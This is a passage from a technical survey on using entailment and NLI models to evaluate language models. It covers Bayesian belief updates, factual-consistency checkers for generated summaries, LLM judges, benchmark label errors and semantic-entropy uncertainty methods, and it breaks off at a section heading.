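One can test whether a model treats a statement as evidence for a claim by checking how the claim's probability changes when the model receives the statement. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) does this with string probabilities. For example, it measures how much "I prefer reading social observers" raises the probability of "My favourite author is Jane Austen" relative to "My favourite author is William Shakespeare". Bayes' theorem gives the size the shift should have, based on the probability the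 model assigns to the same evidence after each author's name.

The expected and actual shifts agreed better in larger models, with a correlation of 0.74 for the best model and 0.48 for the smallest. But the shifts were too small in all the models, typically 30% to 48% of the expected size in the ten for which Imran and colleagues list results. They suspect this has to do with the evidence sentences being much less probable as strings than the authors' names, and they doubt whether string probabilities measure belief at all. The models had at most about 15 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to today's largest ones.

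In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models to state their probabilities instead. In one example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a nearby water-splashing festival should weaken that conclusion. The tests used 240 premise-hypothesis pairs from δ-NLI, each with one sentence that strengthens the hypothesis and one that weakens it. In all 15 set-ups, the stated probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points.

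Introducing the new sentence with "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. Some reduction is reasonable, since the speaker might be wrong. But in several set-ups the probabilities also moved in the wrong direction more often, which caution about hearsay doesn't explain.

The answer format also affected Jhang's results. Models that listed five weighted estimates gave answers at the extreme ends of the scale 6.5 to 39 percentage points less often than models that gave one estimate. In some set-ups the average movement also shrank, by up to 14 points. The evidence was the same in both formats, so a reported P(A | B) depends partly on the answer format. It is not known which format gives the right size of movement, because δ-NLI records only the direction.

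### What the human numbers measure

Chen and colleagues' probabilities are averages of human estimates, not observed frequencies, and an average may not match any annotator's opinion. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* that if one annotator finds a hypothesis very likely and another finds it very unlikely, the average is a medium probability that neither believes. People sometimes split into distinct groups over SNLI pairs, so an average of two or three ratings can easily mislead.

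Kamath and colleagues collected 25 to 30 ratings for each of 210 everyday inferences, such as from a drought to the death of the crops. A statistical test did not find more than one cluster of opinion for any of them. When 30 new people rated a sample of 30 items, the new averages had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the old ones, so averages over this many people are reproducible. But people did not closely agree on a medium probability for any item, so an average near 50% still conceals a wide range of views.

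Unlike people, the eight language models in the study rarely gave medium values, and repeated answers from one model varied much less than answers from different people. More reasoning made no significant difference. A model can therefore match people's judgements well for very likely and very unlikely hypotheses but predict them poorly for the cases in between.

Average probabilities can also be incoherent when each person's probabilities are coherent. Suppose Ann gives B a probability of 0.2 and is sure that A is true if B is, while Ben gives B a probability of 0.8 and is sure that A is false if B is true. P(A and B) is 0.2 for Ann and 0 for Ben, so the average is 0.1. But the averages of P(B) and P(A | B) are both 0.5, and their product is 0.25, not 0.1. Chen and colleagues' annotators also rated different pairs, so the averages don't describe the beliefs of a fixed group.

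Wang and colleagues accept that human estimates are subjective and noisy, but argue that we should judge an estimator mainly by whether it leads to good decisions. This is reasonable, since a weather forecast is useful even if nobody can say what a 70% chance of rain on a particular day refers to. Judging estimators this way also gives a reason to care about coherence. In an example from Li and colleagues, a system gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6. Anyone who treats these numbers as fair prices will pay 1.30 for two bets, exactly one of which pays 1, and will lose 0.30 whatever happens.

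But most of the decisions in Wang and colleagues' tests are choices between alternatives, which only require the estimates to be in the right order. Other decisions depend on how large the estimates are. If publishing a false claim does nine times as much harm as withholding a true one, an editor should publish only claims with a probability above 0.9. An estimator that reports 0.85 when the right value is 0.95, and less for all other claims, could rank every claim correctly and still cause the editor to publish none of them.

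## Checking generated text against a source

Someone checking a generated summary must decide whether the source supports each claim. If it supports all of them, the summary is factually consistent. The usual method treats the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and accepts the summary if its entailment score is high enough. Current language models still hallucinate, which means they make statements that the source does not support. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public ranking from October 2026 in which the latest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% when summarising documents.

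With the source as the premise, the entailment score detects additions. Detecting omissions requires the reverse direction, which checkers of summaries don't need.

Entailment matters in both directions when a text should mean the same as a reference, such as a human translation. Chen and Eger (2022) build scores for such cases in *MENLI*. The reference "I love dogs" does not entail the candidate "I love dogs and cats", although the candidate entails the reference. For translations, they average the scores for the two directions, so perfect entailment scores of 0 and 1 give this candidate 0.5. If the two sentences swap roles, so that the candidate leaves out the cats, it also gets 0.5. Taking the minimum of the two scores instead would give both candidates 0.

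### The first trials on summaries

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) first measured how often summaries of news articles were wrong. Nine crowd workers checked each of 100 summaries from three programs. One program made a mistake in 8% of its summaries. The other two reworded the articles more freely and made mistakes in 25% and 26%. One article reported that Prince George might soon be an older brother because the duchess was about to have her second child, but the summary read "prince george is due to give birth".

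One attempted remedy was to have the program write several summaries and pick the one with the highest entailment score. Each summary sentence was scored against every source sentence and kept its highest score. The summary's score was the average of these.

Each of 107 articles had five candidate summaries, some correct and some incorrect. The summarization program's own first choice was wrong 42.1% of the time. Choosing by BERT's entailment scores reduced this to 28.0%, but an older NLI model raised it to 51.4%, no better than picking at random. Falke and colleagues did not have BERT available for the final test on new articles, so they used ESIM, an older network whose choices had been wrong 39.3% of the time in the first test. When ESIM chose among 100 candidates per article, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. It replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and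 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. The difference could easily be chance, but the test showed no sign of an improvement.

In a simpler experiment, the NLI models scored a correct and an incorrect summary of each of 373 source sentences. ESIM scored the incorrect summary higher in 32.4% of cases and BERT in 35.9%, while people chose it in 16.1%. One source sentence described a home, built for a former Australian prime minister, that had opened for inspection a day after his death. BERT gave an entailment score of 96% to the false claim that "the home was built for inspection". Nearly all its words occur in the source, so the error looks like the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found in models trained on MultiNLI.

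### Scoring pairs of sentences

Early checkers that compared a whole article with a whole summary did little better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues suspected in *SummaC* (2021) that the texts were too long, since NLI models learn mostly from single sentences. In one of their examples, an NLI model scored a three-sentence summary 0.91 against the whole article, although the article did not support the third sentence. When the model compared single sentences, the third scored at most 0.04 against any sentence in the article.

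This example uses invented scores to illustrate the simpler version of SummaC. The summary has two sentences, "A Leeds bakery caught fire on Monday" and "Three people were hurt".

| Source sentence | Score for the fire | Score for the injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A fire broke out at a bakery in Leeds on Monday night. | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Two people needed treatment for smoke inhalation. | 0.01 | 0.10 |
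| The owner plans to reopen in June. | 0.02 | 0.01 |

1. The NLI model scores all six pairs, always with the source sentence as the premise.
2. SummaC keeps the highest score in each column, 0.96 and 0.10. One good source sentence is enough to support a summary sentence.
3. It averages these scores, because the source should support every sentence of the summary. The result is (0.96 + 0.10)/2 = 0.53.

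The second column reveals which sentence is wrong. However, the summary as a whole would pass a threshold of 0.5.

In a second version, step 2 instead counts how many of a summary sentence's scores fall into each of 50 equal intervals between 0 and 1, and a small trained layer turns these counts into one number. A single mistaken high score therefore affects the result less.

Laban and colleagues tested both versions of SummaC on six collections of summaries that people had checked. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of consistent summaries that a checker accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. The simple version reached 72.1% and the trained version 74.4%, compared with 61.3% for an NLI model applied to whole texts. The best earlier method, which generates questions and compares the answers found in the two texts, reached 69.4%.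 It processed about 23 documents a minute, while each version of SummaC processed over 430.

The simple version uses the same formula as Falke and colleagues, so the formula can't explain why SummaC did so much better. Better NLI models explain more of the improvement. With the same formula, an older network trained on photo captions reached only 56.9%. Splitting the texts also helped some models much more than others. It raised the score of a model trained on MultiNLI from 56.4% to 70.3%. Another model, whose training data also included VitaminC, a collection of claims paired with edited Wikipedia passages, scored 72.1% with or without splitting.

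### From many scores to one verdict

Suppose a report makes 20 claims, of which 19 score 0.95 and one scores 0.05. The mean is 0.905 and the minimum is 0.05. A checker that uses the mean accepts the report at any threshold up to 0.9, even if the bad claim is the dose of a drug. One bad claim lowers the mean less in a longer text, so with 99 good claims and one bad one, the mean rises to 0.941.

Taking the mean is still common, though. *HalluScan* (2026) has a language model split a response into claims, then finds the most relevant passage for each claim. Its hallucination score is one minus the average entailment share.

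Scoring a text by its lowest-scoring claim catches a single unsupported claim, but it also lets one wrongly low score fail the whole text. Hobbs and Hinson tested a commercial checker that accepted 89.1% of supported claims, averaged over 11 datasets. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept every claim in only about 10% of reports with 20 supported claims. Laban and colleagues found that replacing the mean with the minimum lowered balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 68.8%, even though most of the summaries they tested had three sentences or fewer.

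Multiplying the claims' entailment scores treats them as probabilities that independent claims are true. Twenty claims scored at 0.95 each would then have a 0.36 probability of all being true. But claims in one report often depend on each other, and an NLI model's scores mainly estimate how annotators would label a pair of texts, so the product has no clear meaning.

Someone correcting the text needs a list of the doubtful claims, with the best source sentence for each, but doesn't need a single score. For automatic decisions, the choice of scoring formula depends on how much harm one false claim can do and how often the checker rejects true ones.

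### Beyond news summaries

*TRUE* (2022) compares 12 methods on 11 datasets, which include summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. Its main measure is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Random guessing would score 50%. The table shows averages over nine of the datasets, because SummaC's NLI model had been trained on data from the other two.

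| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| NLI model with 11 billion parameters, whole texts | 81.5 |
| SummaC, simple version | 81.4 |
| Questions and answers (Q²) | 80.7 |
| Similarity of word vectors (BERTScore) | 71.4 |
| Word overlap | 63.8 |
| Mean score of the first three methods | 86.0 |

The large NLI model did as well on whole texts as SummaC did on pairs of sentences, but a smaller version scored only 76.8. Combining the three best methods helped because they often failed on different examples.

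All three missed some errors that changed only a detail. In one example, the generated text described "philately" as a French word, but the source described it as the English version of a French word. The researchers examined 180 difficult examples by hand and found subtle errors like this in 21 of them.

### Numbers, negation and names

Chen and Eger tested such details systematically. They gave each metric a reference and two candidates, a paraphrase and a near-copy with one error. For a reference about trade of "more than $100 billion a year", the paraphrase spelled out "one hundred billion dollars" and the near-copy said "$814 billion". The metric passed if it scored the paraphrase higher.

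For translations with a reference, two metrics based on NLI models passed 92% of the tests that changed the content. The best of the other metrics passed 80%, and BERTScore passed 61%. The NLI metrics passed more than 90% of the tests on changed names, numbers, pronouns and negations, while most of the others did much worse. Modern NLI models are therefore sensitive to "not", which Glickman and Dagan's word formula did not account for. The NLI metrics performed at about chance level in detecting bad grammar or spelling.

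These results are for finding one inserted error in a single sentence, which is easier than finding a wrong number in a long report. A separate rule for numbers is not an obvious solution. Hobbs and Hinson's system has one, and in their test it rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. That is slightly under 0.5% of each kind, so the rule was about as likely to reject a supported claim as an unsupported one.

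The NLI metrics were worse at predicting how people rate individual translations. Their correlation with human ratings was about 0.45, compared with 0.71 for the best metric trained on such ratings. Human ratings also reflect style and fluency, which entailment does not measure. Combining the two kinds of metric, with 20% to 30% of the weight on the NLI score, improved agreement with people by 5% to 6% on average and performance on the error tests by 14% to 16%.

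For summaries with a reference, the best NLI score took the generated summary as the premise, so it measured how much of the reference the summary covered. When the source was the premise, the best score was the negative of the contradiction probability. This score fits general quality ratings but is risky as a hallucination check, because it does not penalise invented details that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

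### Facts spread over several sentences

"The Leeds bakery that caught fire on Monday plans to reopen in June" follows from the first and third source sentences in the bakery example together, but from neither alone, so SummaC would give it a low score. Comparing it with blocks of two neighbouring source sentences does not help, because the second sentence separates the first from the third. Using such blocks raised the balanced accuracy of SummaC's trained version only from 74.4% to 74.7%.

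*MiniCheck* (2024) introduces small models that learn to combine sentences. Hardly any suitable training data existed, so the researchers had language models write it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim written by a person into separate facts.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, which support the fact only when taken together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
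4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence missing. If a further check confirms that the missing fact no longer follows, this document serves as an example that does *not* support the claim.

A second procedure removes sentences from real documents. The two procedures together produced about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing NLI collection.

The MiniCheck paper also combined ten datasets into a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. Most of the claims came from language models. The largest MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, 70.4% for the best earlier specialised checker and 67.9% for SummaC's simple version. Checking all 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

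### Splitting sentences into claims

A sentence can contain several claims, only some of which are true. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a summary which states that airlines blame weather and labour problems, but "experts disagree". In the source, the expert accepts the weather excuse but rejects the labour one. Many checkers therefore split each sentence into its claims and accept the sentence only if the source supports all of them.

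Splitting sentences into separate facts made little difference to accuracy on LLM-AggreFact. It raised balanced accuracy by 0.3 points for GPT-4 and 1.2 for the simple version of SummaC, but lowered it by 1.4 for the largest MiniCheck model. It also multiplied the number of checks by two to four. A model that has learned to check every fact in a sentence gains nothing from checking them one at a time. Splitting can still help a person locate an error or help a search engine find evidence for each fact.

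Splitting a text into sentences is more useful when the text is longer. Hobbs and Hinson's system asks three models about the parts of a claim and combines their answers. On AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries with several sentences, the system caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while the first of its three models caught 21 when it judged each summary as a whole. The system correctly judged 15 summaries that this model got wrong, and for eight of them the difference came from reading one sentence at a time.

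Splitting can produce claims such as "She resigned in May", which can't be checked without knowing who "she" is. The MiniCheck paper used GPT-4 to replace such references with names from the preceding text. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in seven datasets, but GPT-4's accuracy at checking claims stayed the same and MiniCheck's fell by 0.6 points. One likely reason is that the benchmark already pairs each claim with a document about the right person, so a model can guess whom "she" refers to. A program that has to search for the document first can't rely on that pairing.

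Benchmarks contain many such claims. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, asked a language model whether statements from 14 benchmarks made sense without any context. They removed about 42% of the examples as unverifiable or ambiguous, including "This is not considered overpopulation."

### Long sources and specialist subjects

The three best methods in *TRUE* became less accurate as sources grew beyond about 200 words. Two of them still ranked a consistent text above an inconsistent one more than 82.5% of the time when the source had over 500 words. Methods that compare pairs of sentences are particularly weak on long sources because each extra source sentence is another chance for a mistaken high score. If each source sentence has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly scored as supporting a false claim, then this will happen to at least one of 50 sentences 39%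 of the time.

Newer models are still less accurate on longer sources. Used alone, the first model in Hobbs and Hinson's system had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% for sources under 200 words, 74.2% for 400 to 799 words and 74.7% for longer ones. Subject matter may explain part of this difference, because the longer sources come from a different mix of datasets.

Specialist texts seem even harder. ExpertQA, a part of LLM-AggreFact, contains answers to questions written by experts. In 2024, MiniCheck scored 59.0% on it and GPT-4 scored 59.2%. In November 2026, the six systems with the highest published averages scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. On WiCE, which tests whether Wikipedia's citations support its claims, the best result rose from 80.4% to 87.1% over the same period.

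Bad labels may explain part of this lack of progress. When Seo and colleagues reviewed a sample of 100 ExpertQA examples, the number labelled unsupported fell from 50 to 29, and they set aside 14 examples as ambiguous. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports gaps in the labels for medical texts too, where the first annotators missed both major and minor errors that later reviewers confirmed. If a checker finds one of these errors, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm.

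### Thresholds and false alarms

Laban and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each dataset. MiniCheck's developers used 0.5 for every dataset, because someone who applies a checker to new kinds of text usually has no labels. They found that small changes to the threshold hardly matter, since most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1. For the same reason, the scores seldom identify borderline cases.

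Balanced accuracy can hide many false alarms. RAGTruth, the largest dataset in the current version of LLM-AggreFact, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. Used alone, the first of Hobbs and Hinson's models accepted 92.7% of the supported claims and caught 78.9% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 85.8%. It therefore raised about 1,100 false alarms and caught about 1,000 errors.

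The combined system had a higher balanced accuracy than the single model, 87.8%. It caught about 150 more errors but raised about 1,200 more false alarms, so only one in three of its warnings was right. Anyone who has to follow up every warning might prefer the single model.

### True statements that the source does not contain

Suppose an article mentions a theft in Oslo, and the summary adds that Oslo is the capital of Norway. *TRUE* applies the strict rule that the source alone must support everything in the summary, so this summary is inconsistent even though the addition is true. Laban and colleagues follow the same rule and call such a summary "accurate but inconsistent". They justify the rule partly by earlier findings that most of the facts summarisers added were false.

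The entailment share suits this rule better than P(A | B), which is high for a well-known fact regardless of the source. But annotators also accept some background knowledge, and the strict rule does not specify how much. Seo and colleagues describe a case that requires knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Of the examples they set aside as ambiguous, 20.1% depended mainly on knowledge missing from the document.

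Opinions and personal remarks cause a different kind of false alarm. In one dialogue, a program said it had never heard of stamps and then correctly explained philately. No source could support the first part, and a fact-checker should ignore it. Such statements accounted for 10 of the 62 difficult dialogue responses examined in *TRUE*.

### Small checkers and language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a general language model to judge generated text instead of using a specialised checker. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Less than 1% of papers before 2023 used language models as judges, compared with 46% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked such judges against human evaluation.

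The advantage of larger models in checking factual consistency depends on how much reasoning a claim requires. Seo and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck with OpenAI's o1, which was given nine worked examples. They scored both models by F1, averaged over supported and unsupported claims.

| Examples | MiniCheck, 7 billion | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| From LLM-AggreFact | 82.0 | 85.4 |
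| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 89.8 | 93.2 |
| Claims that combine several facts (Hover) | 74.9 | 85.3 |
| Claims about tables and other complex data (CoverBench) | 59.3 | 75.1 |
| All | 81.2 | 88.7 |

Training can narrow the gap. Seo and colleagues trained another small model on ordinary NLI data and 25,200 artificial claims that required several steps of reasoning. Its score rose from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench.

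Their ranking of models also depends on which labels are used. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases among 1,749 examples. On the original labels, MiniCheck came second of nine models, ahead of o1, which was given no worked examples. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck came fifth and o1 second. They reviewed only examples where at least one of four language models disagreed with the label and three automatic judges approved that model's reasoning. This selection may favour language models over MiniCheck, although they left those four out of the ranking.

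The specialised model did better in another comparison, *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), which measures whether a method's score falls as more errors are inserted into answers. Language models acting as judges were generally weaker than other methods. A cheaper alternative, in which an open language model splits the answer into sentences and an NLI model checks them, detected errors well. The experiment included older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so it doesn't show how the best judges of late 2026 would perform.

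The five highest published averages on LLM-AggreFact in November 2026 belonged to "decision models", which answer a question with a probability instead of text. One of them, Jev, gave probabilities for a claim and its negation that did not quite add up to 1. The benchmark has gained an eleventh dataset since 2024, so this table shows averages over the original ten.

| Checker | Year | Balanced accuracy |
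|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 2024 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 75.3 |
| Nimble-v4, 9 billion parameters | 2026 | 76.7 |
| Nimble-v4-max, 27 billion parameters | 2026 | 78.4 |
| General frontier model, on a sample of claims | 2026 | 78.7 |
| Hobbs and Hinson's system of three models | 2026 | 78.7 |

A specialised model can therefore match a leading general model on this benchmark, but the best specialised models are far larger than the NLI models of 2021. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell their system, report that its lead over the general model is not statistically significant.

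On the sample, which covered all 11 datasets, the general model accepted 79.7% of supported claims and caught 79.5% of unsupported ones. The better of the two decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted 89.5% of supported claims but caught 67.8% of unsupported ones. The general model is therefore the better choice when missed errors matter more than false alarms, and the decision model is better when false alarms matter more.

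Small models remain much cheaper. Hobbs and Hinson cite a 2026 experiment in which ten models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, voting together, scored about 2.9 points lower than a frontier judge at 1/64 of the price. Another option is to use cheap models first and send only the doubtful claims to an expensive one. In Hobbs and Hinson's system, the two cheaper models confidently agreed that a claim was supported in 20% of cases, and were right 98.7% of the time. The expensive model still had to read the other 80%, so the saving was modest.

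Differences of a point or less on these benchmarks mean little, because Hobbs and Hinson's margin of error is about one point in either direction, without counting errors in the labels. Their system's largest lead was on the 57 unsupported summaries in AggreFact-CNN. In Seo and colleagues' sample from the same dataset, review reduced the number of unsupported examples from 47 to 21.

*TRUE* reports wrong labels in 10 of 100 randomly chosen examples, and in 35 of 80 examples that the three best methods all appeared to get wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) therefore reverses the usual order of annotation. Language models first mark a suspected error and give a reason, and people then decide whether the models are right.

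People also disagree about where the errors are. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same texts, and their marks overlapped with an F1 score of only 0.20, or 0.34 by a more lenient measure. The overlap between one person's marks and GPT-4o's was lower, at 0.09 and 0.19.

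## Deciding whether two generated answers mean the same

When there is no source to check a language model's answer against, one can still ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A model that names a different city each time is probably guessing. But the comparison has to ignore differences in wording. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) that "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer.

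In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) treated two answers as meaning the same if each entails the other, a test called bidirectional entailment. They then measured how widely a model's answers to one question spread over different meanings, which they called semantic entropy.

### Grouping step by step

The calculation works as follows.

1. The language model answers the question several times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
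2. The first answer starts a group.
3. An NLI model compares the next answer with one member of each existing group, taking each of the two texts in turn as the premise.
4. If the label is "entailment" both times, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
5. When every answer has a group, the program computes the entropy

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where pᵢ is the probability of group i.

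Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, naming Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The groups have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80 nats. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers were in one group and ln 10, or 2.30, if each had its own group.

This example uses the share of answers in each group as that group's probability. Kuhn and colleagues instead added up the language model's probabilities for the answers in each group. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues divided each group's sum by the total for all the sampled answers, so that the groups' probabilities add up to 1. Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities of their answers, so they also introduced the simpler version that counts answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic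 Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that Farquhar and colleagues' two versions give almost the same group probabilities on average and are about equally good at detecting wrong answers.

Kuhn and colleagues checked the entailment test by hand on 300 generated answers. It was right 92.7% of the time for trivia questions and 95.5% for questions about a given passage. Fewer than 20 answers per question were often enough to estimate uncertainty well. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, or nine if they all match.

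### Added details and templates

Now suppose that two of the seven Canberra answers contain an invented detail. One calls Canberra "a port of two million people" and the other calls it "the oldest city in Australia". Both still entail that Canberra is the capital, but the plain answers do not entail the invented details, so each of the two starts its own group. The groups have 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 members, and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.36, although the model still answers Canberra seven times out of ten.

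Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) encountered this problem with the same question in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*. They wanted to use semantic entropy to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. Several of the small model's answers correctly named Canberra but added a wrong region, invented history or made-up statistics. The entropy was close to its maximum even though almost all the answers named the same city. They solved this by extracting a short final answer from each one and grouping only those.

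The high entropy was a mistake if the program shows the user only the name of the city, since the details are then irrelevant. If the program shows the whole text, the disagreement is a useful warning, because the details are false.

Short answers create the opposite difficulty, since "Canberra" can't be true or false without its question. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, put the question in front of both answers before comparing them. Pishehvar and colleagues tried something similar, with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", and found that it lowered the entailment scores even for nearly identical answers, probably because their NLI model was trained on ordinary sentences and had not seen this format. The lower scores put answers that belonged together into separate groups, so the entropy rose again.

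Two longer answers can also fail the test because they present the same information differently. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives the example of two accurate descriptions of what happens when ice is heated. The NLI model did not classify each description as entailing the other, apparently because they put the information in a different order.

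### Why the order of the answers matters

Comparing a new answer with only one member of each group saves time, but the result can depend on which answer came first. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) illustrates this with a rule for comparing dates in which a missing day or month matches anything. Under this rule, "2000" matches both "1 January 2000" and "2 February 2000", but the two full dates do not match each other.

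- If "2000" comes first, both full dates join its group. There is one group, and the entropy is 0.
- If "1 January 2000" comes first, "2000" joins its group and "2 February 2000" starts another. The entropy is 0.64.

Strict bidirectional entailment avoids this problem because it is transitive. But a program has to rely on an NLI model's scores and a threshold. In the earlier chain of texts, neighbours had conditional probabilities of 0.9 and the two ends had 0.8. With a threshold of 0.85, the middle text matches both ends, but the ends do not match each other.

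Merging all answers linked by any chain of matches would make the result independent of order, but in the date example it would always put 1 January and 2 February in the same group. Requiring a new answer to match every member of a group would keep the two dates apart, but "2000" would then be grouped with whichever full date came first.

### Links instead of groups

Other methods avoid the yes-or-no decision by keeping a weight between every two answers. McCabe and colleagues describe two of them.

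Lin and colleagues (2023) average the entailment scores for the two directions. They treat the answers as points in a network, with these averages as the strengths of the links, and estimate the number of different meanings from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network. When the links are 1 within groups and 0 between them, the estimate is the number of groups. For just two answers with a link of w, it is

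number of meanings = 2 / (1 + w),

if each answer has a link of 1 with itself. A link of 0.5 therefore gives 1.33 meanings.

Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the NLI model's labels to set the strength, w, of the link between each pair of answers. Each direction adds 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, so w ranges from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5. The method then applies a formula for how heat would spread through the network of answers and computes an entropy from the result. For two answers, at the setting that McCabe and colleagues used, this is the ordinary entropy of two shares in the ratio 1 to exp(−0.6w).

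The table shows the results for two answers, assuming that the NLI model makes no mistakes and scores entailment as either 0 or 1.

| Relation between the two answers | Semantic entropy | Number of meanings (Lin) | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 0 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Only one entails the other | 0.69 | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| Neither entails the other, but both can be true | 0.69 | 2 | 0.65 |
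| They contradict each other | 0.69 | 2 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy treats an answer that adds a detail the same way as one that contradicts. Both alternatives treat the added detail as closer to a paraphrase, and kernel language entropy also separates contradictory answers from those that are only different. Kernel language entropy is above zero even for two paraphrases, which get 0.54, so its values are useful only for comparing questions with the same number of sampled answers.

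A third approach compares sentence vectors instead of using an NLI model. Grewal and colleagues use the vectors' cosine similarity as a graded measure, while *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their vectors and then computes the entropy as before. This takes less computation, but contradictory sentences can have very similar vectors, so closeness does not guarantee the same meaning.

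### Keeping the direction

Adding or averaging the two directions loses the information about which answer says more. To judge a single answer, it is more useful to take the other answers as premises and calculate its support, the fraction of them that entail it. In the Canberra example, six of the other nine answers entail a plain "Canberra", so its support is 0.67. None entails "Canberra, a port of two million people", so its support is 0. If the program splits this longer answer into two claims, the city's name has a support of 0.67 and the population has 0, which identifies the invented part.

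SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, similarly compares each sentence of one answer with several other sampled answers. Some versions use an NLI model for the comparison, while others use word overlap or vector similarity.

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested approximations of SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy on seven sets of questions. It scored them by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 if every wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than every correct one. The best SelfCheckGPT variants reached 0.58 and semantic entropy 0.60, so neither was much better than guessing. This is weak evidence, because the paper labelled an answer as correct if its sentence vector was close enough to that of a reference answer, and an answer with a wrong name or number can easily pass that test.

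### How well the groups match human ones

McCabe and colleagues compared automatic groupings of answers with those of one human annotator. They collected 131 questions with several correct answers, such as a request for a piece of music by Beethoven, and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one 100 times. The annotator then sorted the answers by meaning.

On questions whose answers had more than one meaning, an NLI model agreed with the annotator on 85% of pairs. GPT-4o-mini, asked about entailment in both directions, agreed on 84%. Methods that grouped sentence vectors agreed on 66% to 82%, depending on the method and on how close two vectors had to be to count as the same meaning. On a measure that ignores pairs that both the program and the annotator kept apart, the best vector method scored 0.87, against 0.84 for the entailment methods. Vector methods can therefore compete with entailment if they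 use the right distance threshold, but a poor threshold lowers agreement by far more than the difference between the two entailment methods.

Grouping answers by entailment can also make wrong answers harder to detect, even though better groups should make this easier. Chejarla tested eight open language models on 6,000 questions from six collections. For the two collections with short factual answers, Chejarla first counted answers as the same only if they matched exactly, ignoring punctuation, articles and capitalisation. Replacing exact matching with an entailment test by a small NLI model, which can recognise paraphrases, lowered the AUROC of every method based on agreement by 0.011 to 0.026.

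Chejarla checked 200 pairs that the entailment test had merged and found that 8% were clearly wrong. Wrong merges hide disagreement between answers. For example, if the NLI model put Sydney in the same group as Canberra, the groups of 7, 2 and 1 would become 9 and 1, and the entropy would fall from 0.80 to 0.33. Chejarla did not test how far the wrong merges explain the lower scores, and a better NLI model might give a different result. But when most answers are names or numbers, exact matching already groups most of them correctly, so entailment adds little and can still introduce errors.

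A language model can also judge whether answers match. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* by Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), the model is given the question, one answer and a list of short labels from earlier answers. It either chooses a label from the list or writes a new one. This takes only one call per answer, but the order of the answers can matter too, because earlier answers determine which labels are on the list for later ones.

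Matta and colleagues cite an audit in which such judges were about 94% accurate on short factual questions. The most common mistake was splitting long-winded refusals to answer into separate groups, which matters less than confusing two real answers. Even so, if each of ten answers had an independent 6% chance of ending up in the wrong group, 46% of questions would have at least one misplaced answer. When all ten answers mean the same, wrongly separating one of them raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33.

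### Meanings that ten answers miss

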